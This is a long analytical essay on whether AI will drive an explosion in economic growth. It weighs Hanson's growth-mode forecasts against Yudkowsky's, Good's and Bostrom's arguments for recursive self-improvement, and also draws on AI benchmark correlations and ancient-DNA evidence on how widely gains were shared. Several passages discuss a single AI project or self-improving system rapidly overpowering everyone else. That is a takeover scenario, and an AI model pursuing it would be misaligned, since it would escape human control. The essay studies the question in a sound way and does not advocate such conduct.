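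Hanson also measures each mode by the growth in total output it brought about. On this basis, industry has already produced more growth than either earlier mode, and the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The sum of exponentials gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. "Within a century" fairly describes the middle of these dates, but they span two hundred years, and some had already passed when he wrote.

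He also works out how such a transition would begin, assuming a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and a transition as gradual as the industrial one. If the new mode first became noticeable in 2041, by raising the growth rate by 6% (from 4% to 4.24%, say), the effect in 2040 would have been less than 0.4%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Annual growth figures would therefore give only a few years' warning, although the new sector would have been growing fast on a small scale for some time before.

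### Testing the method on earlier data

Hanson checked his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much output would grow by 2000. Output grew 37-fold. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. The CES version predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the takeover by industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 years from the full series. Hanson concludes that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of speed.

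The test is easier than it looks, because industrial growth was well under way by 1900. It shows that the models can project a transition that has already begun, but Hanson's prediction requires forecasting one that hasn't. The agreement between 6.4 and 6.3 years also shows only that the estimate is stable, since the world economy has never grown that fast.

Hanson's fitted figures allow a rough version of the harder test. Someone in 1700 who knew the doubling times for brains, hunting and farming could have applied the two earlier speed-ups to farming's 909 years. That gives a next doubling time of between 3.7 and 6 years, which is close to the fitted 6.3 and within about a factor of four of the observed 15. Assuming that farming would last 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, would have put the takeover by industry at around the year 3200, more than a thousand years late. The method would therefore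 have roughly predicted the size of the change, which nobody expected at the time, but would have been almost useless for predicting its date.

### What would make growth jump

Hanson's fitted curves don't explain why growth should stay steady for millennia and then jump. He chose the number of modes to match the data. Unlike the ideas-based models that Open Philanthropy reviewed, his paper has no equation that generates each mode from the one before it.

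Hanson suggests an informal mechanism. Some parts of an economy always grow much faster than the whole, but they nearly always slow down once the size of the total economy limits them. Very rarely, a fast-growing part changes the rest so much that the whole economy speeds up to match it. This may be possible only once the economy has reached a certain size, density or level of technology. Farming villages in 3000 BCE, for example, could hardly have supported a scientific journal. In a variant of the idea, the number of chances an economy gets to discover a new mode is proportional to its size. Either way, transitions should come at roughly predictable sizes of the economy, which is why Hanson counts doublings of output instead of years.

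Elsewhere he gives an equation that does produce a slow and a fast regime, although only one change between them. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, models the supply and demand for investment. People will invest only if the return makes up for waiting and for the fact that they expect to be richer later. Combining that condition with the rate at which capital produces more capital gives, with his standard value for people's aversion to risk,

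total growth = s · (p − n) / (i − s)

Here s is the share of capital that goes into making more capital, p is the rate at which people discount the future, n is population growth, and i is the share of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps. With Hanson's figures for 1995 (p = 3%, n = 1.4%, i = 50% and s = 34%), the formula gives 3.4% growth. If s rises to 45%, growth is about 14%, and if s rises to 49%, growth is 78%. Growth increases without limit as s approaches i.

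Hanson estimates that the ratio of s to i rose from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995. If that trend continued, the ratio would reach 100% around 2150, but he admits that his value for i is somewhat arbitrary, so the date is very rough. The model is more useful for showing what a single technology would have to do to make the change come sooner. It would have to raise the return on the worst investment that anyone in the world still makes, which means improving almost every kind of capital at once. Hanson thought computers had not done this because their users still had to wait for slow processes such as training specialists.

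Machine intelligence might meet that condition. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) points out that farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them would change the total very little. Wages make up about two-thirds of income, so a technology that could replace human labour would affect nearly the whole economy.

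One obvious objection is that machines have been replacing workers for centuries without any such jump. Hanson pictures the tasks in an economy as a landscape and the ability of machines as a rising sea, with machines doing the tasks under water and people doing those on dry land. So far the water has risen up a slope, covering a few tasks at a time and usually raising the value of the tasks that remained. If much of the land is a wide plateau at about human level, a small rise would flood a huge area at once. Hanson expected this because he thought the most likely route to machine intelligence was brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a particular human brain, which would be about as good as a person at most things. AI systems that are excellent at some tasks and poor at others would take over work less evenly, so the jump should be more gradual than he expected.

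Hanson thinks that once machines do most of the work, the speed at which factories can make new workers could by itself easily double or quadruple the growth rate. Falling computing costs would raise it further, as would the larger sums that a richer economy spends on improving computers. None of this requires machines more intelligent than people. Hanson mentions formal models of machine intelligence in which the doubling time falls to about a year, or possibly much less. The mechanism supports a large acceleration, but more extreme speeds, such as a doubling time of two weeks, come only from the analogy with earlier jumps.

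### How much a few transitions can support

Only two of Hanson's speed-ups, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, are changes in economic growth, and two cases are too few for a precise forecast. If speed-ups, measured in halvings of the doubling time, follow a bell curve, a standard calculation from the two known values, 7.9 and 7.2, gives a 95% range for the next one that runs from a slight slowdown to a speed-up of almost 40,000-fold. Adding the change from brains to hunting narrows the range to between about 50-fold and 650-fold, which means a doubling time between three and a half days and seven weeks. Nearly all of the forecast's apparent precision therefore depends on treating the size of animal brains as comparable to world output, and Hanson says the two are not directly comparable.

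He accepts that the evidence is thin and gets more speculative the further back one looks. But he argues in IEEE Spectrum that these transitions are among the few concrete guides available, and that it would be foolish to ignore the patterns, even though it would also be foolish to be confident that every one will continue. This is a reasonable case for giving the forecast some weight, but not for trusting the figure of two weeks over two months or two years.

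A more basic criticism is that the method has no rule for when to apply it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gives the example of judging whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction. Anyone would answer by working out what the bomb does, not by pointing out that past economic transitions took much longer than an explosion. The essay argues that we can tell whether the history of growth is relevant only after doing this kind of causal reasoning. A reply beneath the essay, evidently by Hanson, objects that the critic complains about arbitrary estimates but offers no other basis for estimating rates.

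Both have a point. Causal reasoning has to show that AI could replace most human labour before anyone can treat it as a transition like those to farming and industry. Once that is shown, past transitions are relevant evidence about how large and sudden the change might be, and the essay offers no better figures.

Hanson's series of modes can also lead to infinite output, as the hyperbolic models do, even though growth within each mode is exponential. If new modes kept arriving after about eight doublings of output, each some 150 times faster than the one before, the mode after industry would last about four months, the next less than a day, and the one after that less than ten minutes. An unlimited number of modes would fit into the first five months, and output would reach infinity within that time.

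The steps follow much the same law as the smooth curve. Output doubled 8.9 times while hunting was dominant, and the next mode's doubling time was shorter by 7.9 halvings. For farming, the figures are 7.6 and 7.2. Dividing the second number in each pair by the first gives a scale exponent B of about 0.9, close to Kremer's value of 1. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* similarly describes economic history as a feedback process that looks smooth over thousands of years but breaks up into separate improvements when seen more closely. The dispute over whether steps fit the record better than a curve is therefore more about how suddenly the next acceleration will come than about whether to expect one.

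Hanson avoids the infinity by predicting only one more mode. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect an endless series, because growth would soon run into physical limits. Even if a mode went through twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would last only forty years at a comparatively slow doubling time of two years.

### How Hanson's dates have changed

Hanson has kept the basic model for more than twenty-five years, while his forecasts have become slower and later. In 2008 he still expected a speed-up of between 60-fold and 250-fold, after which the economy would double in a week to a month. Those numbers are consistent only if growth starts from the 6.3-year doubling time in the CES model. The 15-year doubling time he gives in the same article would lead to a range of three weeks to three months. He wrote that a new mode was either already overdue or, by comparison with brain growth,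 due by around 2075.

By 2023 Hanson was much less specific about the date. In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expects the transition sometime in the next few centuries and thinks it would last roughly a decade. The economy might then double every few months or faster, and yet another transition might follow within a year or two. He considers AI the most likely cause, whether as brain emulations or in a stranger form, but he doesn't expect a local explosion.

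One reason for the delay is population. Hanson has come to expect that low birth rates will shrink the world's population and slow innovation. Show notes in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* list an innovation pause of several centuries and the prospect of full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years among the topics of an interview with him. Together, the two topics suggest that if AI can take over innovation before the population falls too far, the next mode could still arrive this century. Otherwise, the world might have to wait until population recovers.

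In early 2026 Hanson still described AI mainly as something that might bring forward changes that were coming anyway, and he gave no new date for human-level AI. A shorter timeline for AI would contradict his recent dates but not his model. The growth record was never a reliable guide to when the next mode would start, and the estimates of that mode's speed don't depend on its start date.

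## The world's mental capability as a gradual, shared accumulation

Hanson expects the economy to speed up enormously, but he thinks it very unlikely that one AI project will outgrow everyone else. These views are consistent if growth is driven by the world's mental capability, meaning the total ability of all people, institutions and machines together to do mental tasks. This includes a surveyor's training, the map she works from, the archive that keeps the map and the computer that checks her angles. On this view, AI adds to a total that was already rising.

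Over the past 20,000 years, the world's mental capability has grown through better tools, more knowledge and new ways of working together, not through bigger brains. The writer Magnus Vinding points out that people 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and that some groups may have had brains 15–20% larger than today's average.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes earlier gains in the world's mental capability as intelligence explosions, each of which created a larger thinking unit rather than a better individual brain. Language let each generation start from what the previous one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding how the accounts served the wider economy. AI models extend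 the series because they learn from the text these people left behind.

The same essay reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between several points of view, and that strengthening the debate makes their answers more accurate. This is evidence that discussion helps reasoning, but weaker evidence that progress must be spread across many organisations, because one company can run the whole debate on its own computers.

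A gradual accumulation can still change pace. In a short reply reprinted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson also applies his pattern of rare, large transitions to humanity's total capacity. Famous inventions often fall between these transitions. In IEEE Spectrum, he counts writing and computers among the innovations that did not by themselves change their era's growth rate.

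### Why no single series exists

Anyone who wanted to plot the world's mental capability would probably start with four quantities.

| Quantity | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People | The number of minds at work | Training and tools |
| Years of schooling | Some of the training | What pupils learn, and all skills from before schools existed |
| Researchers or journals | Work on new ideas | How much each researcher discovers |
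| Computing power | Mental work by machines | Whether the calculations are useful |

These measures grew at very different rates. World population grew about eightfold between 1750 and 2000. If the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years over the same period, as Hanson estimates, it grew about 100,000-fold.

Combining the measures is no easier. Suppose the economy had only two mental tasks, arithmetic and negotiation, and computers made arithmetic a billion times faster while better communication made negotiation twice as fast. The ordinary average of the two gains is about 500 million. The geometric average, which multiplies them and takes the square root, is about 45,000. But if each task originally took up half the time of every job, people could finish only about four times as many jobs, because negotiation would still take a quarter of the original time.

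Economists usually solve this problem by weighting each task by its price. Arithmetic is now almost free, so its enormous improvement would count for little. But a price-weighted total of everything people and machines do is close to gross world product, so it couldn't serve as independent evidence about the growth of output.

Measures of AI ability also have the problem of scale that affects chess ratings. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. The first is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that she is 50% better. The evaluation group METR instead measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in human working time. If capability were proportional to that length, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than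 all the progress before it. We can therefore be confident that the world's mental capability has risen, but not that it has followed any particular curve.

### Hanson's reply to Bostrom

In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* takes a local explosion seriously. Hanson agrees that machines will probably do nearly every mental task better than people one day. But he doubts that a project that has a tiny share of the world's resources and is weaker than one person with ordinary tools could overpower everyone within weeks.

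Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks, so raising it substantially means getting better at a lot of them. He argues that minds do these tasks with many modules, which are specialised parts that evolution has refined separately. Reading a map, for instance, takes vision, memory, language and a sense of direction. Programmers also build libraries of modules and combine them. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and a much better system would need thousands of better ones. Hanson thinks that is far more innovation than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons could produce.

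The other half of his argument is about trade. A team that improves a module usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets other people build on it. Suppose a project employs 1% of the world's software researchers, and the world makes 10,000 useful improvements a year. The project makes about 100 of them. If it keeps those secret and buys everyone else's, it has 10,000 new improvements while its rivals have 9,900, a lead of about 1%. To innovate faster than everyone else put together, its researchers would have to be about a hundred times as productive as the rest.

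Better software makes it easier to write more software, but this feedback doesn't by itself put one project ahead. If the benefit is nearly as strong outside the project as inside it, everyone speeds up together. Secrecy would stop rivals from copying the project's work, but the project would also lose the revenue it needs to grow.

Hanson expects superintelligence to be spread out, as industry was. Industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in thousands of places. He compares the idea of a local explosion to what someone in the year 1000 might have imagined after hearing that "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful and that it involved iron and coal. That person might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and using it to make everyone in his town submit to him.

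Hanson makes an exception for brain emulation, because an emulation that almost works isn't much use, so the final improvement could bring a sudden gain. Otherwise he relies partly on his nine years as an AI researcher, during which he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures (overall system designs) make a huge difference. He also thinks most progress in software has had to wait for cheaper hardware. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces fifteen compressed arguments of this kind and agrees with a reader that the works Hanson cites support them less strongly than his wording suggests. Hanson's timing was also poor, since in 2014 he thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries".

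A commenter on the 2014 post objects that some of the fastest changes come from reorganising things that already exist. For example, Malcolm McLean's idea of moving goods in standard containers reorganised world trade, though ships and trucks already existed. This is a good objection to the claim that broad progress needs thousands of separate improvements. It is weaker against the argument about copying, because rival shipping companies could see the containers on the dock and copy the idea.

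### General-purpose models and the modules argument

Large language models don't fit the modules argument well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how models trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text began to beat specialised programs at one language task after another. If skills depended on thousands of modules that had to be improved one by one, we would expect AI to master tasks separately, as it did with chess and Go.

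Open Philanthropy had raised this possibility with Hanson two years after his reply to Bostrom. *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) reports that Open Philanthropy's staff found it plausible that a few insights could let an AI system learn quickly in many areas. The finished system might be as complicated as Hanson expected, but a simple learning method would have produced that complexity. Hanson answered that intelligence is probably fragmented, as industries are. Google's software advances, for example, gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy.

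Test scores now allow a rough check. Epoch AI compared results on 17 AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so a model that does well at one kind of task usually does well at others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a positive correlation between every pair of the twelve benchmarks on a leaderboard of AI models. Among the 96 model versions with a score on all twelve, a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. The figure for tests of people is typically 40–60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

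However, scores can be correlated without a single underlying ability. Hanson notes that this would happen even if modules varied independently, as long as each task used many of them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a similar explanation of human test scores in 1916. Suppose a mind has 1,000 equally important modules and each task uses 500 of them at random. Two tasks will then share about 250 modules, half of those each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

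Each benchmark would have to use about four-fifths of all the modules to produce the average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data this way. Even with that much overlap, improving any one module would barely change a score. So we can't infer from the correlations whether one innovation could improve everything at once.

Part of the correlation also arises because newer models have more computing power, more data and better training than older ones, so they tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's analysis, release date explains about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for release date lowers that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to about 60%, but it remains dominant.

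Hanson's best reply comes from a distinction in Epoch AI's essay. General capability could be "deep", with one underlying ability governing performance on tasks that look unrelated, or "contingent", where developers work on each skill separately and improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way.

Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent explanation. After general capability, the next pattern in its data separates Anthropic's Claude models from several OpenAI models, though it is only borderline significant. The Claude models did well on tasks that involve acting on a computer but less well on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data and practice environments, which would be strange if every skill improved automatically along with the others.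 Zhu also found that several factors predict a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than one factor does, although the result reversed with some prediction methods.

Krakauer's data suggest that AI models' skills may be becoming less correlated. On four benchmarks, the leading component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. The later group contains four models, so this is weak evidence at best.

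The evidence counts against the strong version of the modules argument, because one learning method can clearly improve many skills at once. The weaker version, that broad ability requires separate spending on each skill, may still be true. If so, a small, low-budget project couldn't develop broad ability, but a company rich enough to pay for every skill might. The case against a local explosion therefore depends more on whether rivals can copy, buy or rediscover a better learning method before its inventor gets too far ahead.

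### Whether the gains will be shared

In *Foom Debate, Again* (Overcoming Bias, 2013), Hanson argues that the transitions to humans, farming and industry came mainly from better ways to share innovations, and that each spread its gains more equally than the last. Early humans pulled ahead of other primates because culture let them pass on what they learned. He told Open Philanthropy that networks of experts, such as scientific societies, mattered more to the Industrial Revolution than the steam engine did. He calls this history a useful but weak guide. Yudkowsky, his main opponent on this question, dismisses such comparisons as "reference class tennis", because each side can pick the precedent it likes.

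Overcoming Bias' *History of Transition Inequality* (2008) gives the figures behind the claim. A few thousand early humans may be the ancestors of everyone alive. When farming spread into Europe, Africa and Bali, the incoming farmers supplied roughly 20–50% of the later population, and the locals supplied the rest. Western Europeans were about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubts that more than half of people today descend from them. He concludes that starting the Industrial Revolution multiplied their share of descendants by less than 2.5, though a rise from 18% to 50% would multiply it by nearly 2.8.

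Ancient DNA complicates the farming figure. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* describes how farmers from Anatolia largely replaced the hunter-gatherers of western and central Europe, while farming spread in the Baltic region with little or no ancestry from newcomers. *Bayesian estimation of partial population continuity using ancient DNA* estimates that by about 2500 BCE, farmers in central Europe drew about 25% of their ancestry from Anatolia and the Near East, 65% from hunter-gatherers absorbed elsewhere in western Europe, and less than 9% from local hunter-gatherers.

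The 25% figure fits Hanson's range, although the same model gives 81% for DNA inherited only through mothers. But the people already living in central Europe did badly. The farmers shared with people who joined them on the way, but this did little for the people they reached last.

Counting descendants also understates how much Western Europe gained from the Industrial Revolution. Hanson admits that the region gained more in income than in population, and income is closer to what most people worry about with AI. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho warns that, without the right policies, AI could create more inequality than anything so far, and considers colonialism's devastation of indigenous societies the closest precedent. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* points out that farmers took land from nomads by force instead of buying it. Even if many AI developers advance together, people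 who have nothing those developers need could still lose out.

In *Outside View of Singularity* (Overcoming Bias, 2008), Hanson gives three reasons for the trend towards sharing. Fewer generations now pass in each doubling of the economy, so early movers have less time to multiply. Better communication lets others learn an innovation instead of being displaced by those who have it. Groups that depend on one another also find it harder to displace one another, which is why Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe.

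AI could reverse the first reason. If a generation lasts 25 years, the hunting economy took about 9,000 generations to double and the farming economy took 36, while the modern economy takes less than one. But if a developer could copy an AI system in an hour and the economy doubled every two weeks, more than 300 rounds of copying would fit into each doubling. Hanson acknowledges that this reason is sensitive to generation times and considers the other two more robust.

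Learning from others also depends on access to their work. Neighbours can watch a farmer plant wheat, but a company can keep its AI model on its own servers and sell only the answers. A reader made this objection in a comment on Hanson's 2008 post. Measurements of the gaps between AI developers are better evidence of how quickly rivals catch up than the history of farming is.

### Vinding's two models of growth

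Even if capability remains widely shared, its growth could speed up or continue as before. Vinding's forecast depends on distinguishing two meanings of intelligence. One is individual cognitive ability, the kind of thing IQ tests try to measure. The other is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes clever engineers, but also rockets, fuel, factories and the tools that built the factories.

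In Vinding's Model 1, individual cognitive ability is by far the main driver of progress and the main limit on it. Once machines surpass people at enough mental tasks, they take over the work of improving technology, and growth explodes. In Model 2, human thinking is only one limit among many. Tools have helped make better tools for centuries, so recursive self-improvement is already under way across the whole economy, and machines that surpass people at more mental tasks continue this old process. Vinding prefers Model 2 and expects growth to continue roughly along its existing trend, with a gradual decline more likely than an explosion.

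Vinding's main evidence is that growth has slowed while machines have taken on more mental work. World growth averaged above 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% in the 2010s. The economy has doubled roughly three times since 1960, and in Vinding's reading of the historical estimates, growth was faster at the end of every earlier run of three doublings than at the start. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950, yet no explosion followed. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, mentions a September 2026 article in which the technologist Ramez Naam, whom Vinding counts as a supporter of Model 2, similarly argues that an intelligence explosion is not imminent.

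The slowdown is evidence against a simple version of Model 1, in which each mental task that machines take over speeds up growth. But slower population growth explains part of the slowdown. Model 2 also doesn't by itself imply steady growth, since Hanson too sees capability as widely spread and still expects it to accelerate.

In an economy with only arithmetic and negotiation, where each takes half the time in every job, a billion-fold improvement in arithmetic alone can at most double output, because people still have to negotiate. A billion-fold improvement in both would raise output a billion-fold. Growth could therefore have been modest for decades while computers did only some of the thinking, and still explode once they can do all of it, unless energy, materials or some other physical limit holds output back.

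## A sudden explosion that economic history does not foreshadow

I. J. Good's argument for an explosion starts with a single machine rather than an economy. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century, and that people would then never need to invent anything else.

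Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already described how engineers might start such an explosion. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a baby would probably cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected science to advance far faster than ever before, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

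The date was badly wrong, but the comparison with Newton has lasted. If an ordinary mind and a great one differ little in engineering terms, AI might move quickly from the first to the second.

Good's argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be. If every machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as capable as the first machine. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving, no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. The case for a sudden explosion therefore depends on something like the further assumption that a more intelligent designer can produce a correspondingly more intelligent design. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, as quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013).

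### Growth produced by an unchanging brain

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the pace of AI progress on their shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. Their largest disagreement was about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

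Yudkowsky's main objection to using economic history as a guide to AI progress is that human brains of nearly constant design produced all past growth. The first farmers had the same prefrontal cortex and cerebellum as today's chip designers. Writing and science changed how people use their brains, but nobody has yet used an invention to redesign the brain itself. The growth record therefore shows what happens when minds improve other things but not their own design. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving the same system that makes the improvements.

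Yudkowsky illustrates the point with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The futurist Ray Kurzweil once showed him a chart that extended the trend in computing power past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace should stay the same once minds that powerful could design the chips. At a million times human speed, a year of thinking takes 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing passes in about 21 hours. Engineers that fast would be unlikely to need eighteen months for each new generation of chips. Experiments and factories would slow them down, so Yudkowsky claims only that progress would speed up, not that he knows how fast it would be.

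The Lucas critique in economics describes a similar problem. For a time, American data showed that higher inflation went with lower unemployment. When the Federal Reserve tried to exploit this pattern by allowing more inflation, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the pattern shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued more generally that a pattern in past data may not hold once the behaviour behind it changes. Yudkowsky thinks that past growth rates, likewise, may not hold once the minds behind them change.

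Hanson prefers the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases instead of the details of the present one. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by remembering when they finished last year than by planning this year's trips. He also thinks new theories are too easy to invent, so forecasters should rely on ideas that have already worked on familiar problems. Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for shopping, because one Christmas is much like another, but he thinks it fails when the new case differs from the old cases more than the old cases differ from one another.

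Hanson then tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to thinking itself matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, and writing and science should have caused the later accelerations. But the three accelerations in Hanson's data were similar in size. Few people in early farming societies could write, and their writing did little to improve farming. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into a loose account. Hanson asked why, in that case, anyone should expect a future change in thinking to speed up growth.

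His question removes some of the historical support for Yudkowsky's theory, but it doesn't make the growth record a reliable guide. Writing and science didn't change the brain's design, so we can't infer from their effects what redesigning the brain would do.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed less than their argument suggests. Yudkowsky said he could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years if the next big innovation were a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points. He couldn't believe that those drugs and a self-redesigning AI would both lead to a doubling time of one month. Hanson replied that he hadn't claimed this, because his forecast covered all the innovations that might come next, and each could bring a different growth rate. He also put the chance that the next transition would break the pattern at between a quarter and a half. So someone who thinks the next innovation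 will be a self-redesigning AI can accept Hanson's method and still expect faster growth than he forecast.

### Natural selection and the rise of humans

Yudkowsky's own account of history has only a few turning points. For about nine billion years after the Big Bang, nothing built on earlier successes. A star that burned for an unusually long time passed nothing on to the next star. Then, on Earth, some molecules began to copy themselves with occasional errors. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and further errors could improve on those.

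He argues that the amount of living matter is a poor measure of how far this process had advanced. He imagines replacing several tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells. The total mass would collapse, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years, and a handful of doublings would make up the lost mass. A measure of output such as gross world product could similarly miss an important change in how well something thinks.

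The rise of humans is a better-documented example. Over about five million years, the brains of our ancestors grew roughly fourfold while their basic anatomy changed little. Natural selection works slowly. By the standard formulas that Yudkowsky uses, a mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population. In a population of 500,000, spreading takes about 875 generations, or about 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. Few such changes can have built on one another since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have developed the ability to travel to the Moon.

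Population figures would have been little help in predicting the explosion that followed. Hanson's series has about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE, so someone counting large animals then would have had no reason to single out humans.

### Returns on cognitive investment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats this history as a question about investment. A mind can put its effort, or the money it earns, into more computing power, faster computers or better ways of thinking. Each improvement then helps produce the next one. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new fissions each fission causes.

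| Value of k | Yudkowsky's name | What he describes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Each gain leads to a smaller one, and self-improvement dies out |
| Slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, which ends up doubling every month to every year |
| Far above 1, with quick reinvestment | Intelligence explosion | One AI system rapidly improves itself until it far surpasses people |

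Progress would fizzle out if each equal step required exponentially more effort. A million units of work might then return only 13.8 units, the natural logarithm of a million. Reinvesting those 13.8 units would raise the return by about 0.0001%.

When k is above 1, the speed of growth also depends on how long each gain takes to produce the next. Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942 and ran it at k = 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes, because the reaction relied on the 0.6% of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, rewriting software or renting more computers is much faster than building a new chip factory. An AI system that could improve by 0.1% an hour and compound the gains would be more than 6,000 times better after a year, far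 ahead of one that waited a year for a hundredfold improvement.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligence explosion differs from a general economic speed-up. In Hanson's model of brain emulations, the economy doubles within months because companies can copy skilled workers almost at once, but no worker is smarter than the people alive today. Yudkowsky expects faster or larger minds to matter more than extra ones, and better-designed minds to matter most. No number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human scientist. Hanson responded that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he thinks it is negligible. Vernor Vinge makes a similar distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where he calls superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expects only a glut of technical advances that people never fully absorb.

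#### What human evolution says about the returns

Human evolution is Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle. By his dates, our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and about 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. If each step in intelligence had been ten times harder than the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

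Brain size is also evidence against sharply diminishing returns to thinking. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been worth little, a mutation that let the brain do the same thinking with less energy would have led to a smaller brain and lower energy use. Brains grew instead, much as people may spend more on lighting after it becomes cheaper.

The value of each mutation can't have fallen very far either. If the typical advantage had dropped from 3% to 0.3%, evolution would nearly have stopped, because each useful mutation would have been a tenth as likely to spread and would have taken ten times as long to do so.

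This evidence has gaps, some of which Yudkowsky points out. Three named fossil species are not equally spaced on a scale of intelligence. Competition between early humans probably came to depend more on brains, and this extra pressure could hide some diminishing returns. Small mental advantages might also have brought unusually large rewards if everyone wanted the cleverest mate, a kind of reward that an AI system working on a scientific problem doesn't get.

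Even steady returns wouldn't by themselves imply an explosion within days. If capability rises by a fixed amount for each unit of work, it grows linearly under constant outside pressure, as in evolution. It grows exponentially if the mind does the work itself and does more as it improves. The doubling time depends on how much work the mind can do and how much work each improvement takes, and we can't learn either from fossils. The evolutionary record is therefore fairly good evidence against a fizzle, but weak evidence about whether to expect combustion or an explosion.

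Yudkowsky also thinks Good set the starting point too high. Natural selection can't plan, yet it produced human intelligence, so self-improvement might take off well before a machine surpasses people at everything. His median estimate is that an explosion would need an AI much more capable than a program that optimises other programs, but significantly less capable than a sped-up copy of the mathematician John von Neumann working on many problems at once. AI systems below this threshold get stuck without human help, but once a system passes it, each improvement makes the next easier to reach, so he expects few systems to spend long between these two states.

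### Bostrom's crossover and the speed of takeoff

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses a similar idea as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply almost all the effort. After the point Bostrom calls the "crossover", the system's own work is the main source of its improvement.

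Growth after the crossover depends on recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further. If recalcitrance stays constant while the system's contribution rises in proportion to its ability, growth becomes exponential. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth can be hyperbolic. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to the system's ability, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at a constant speed, so reaching the crossover is not enough for an explosion.

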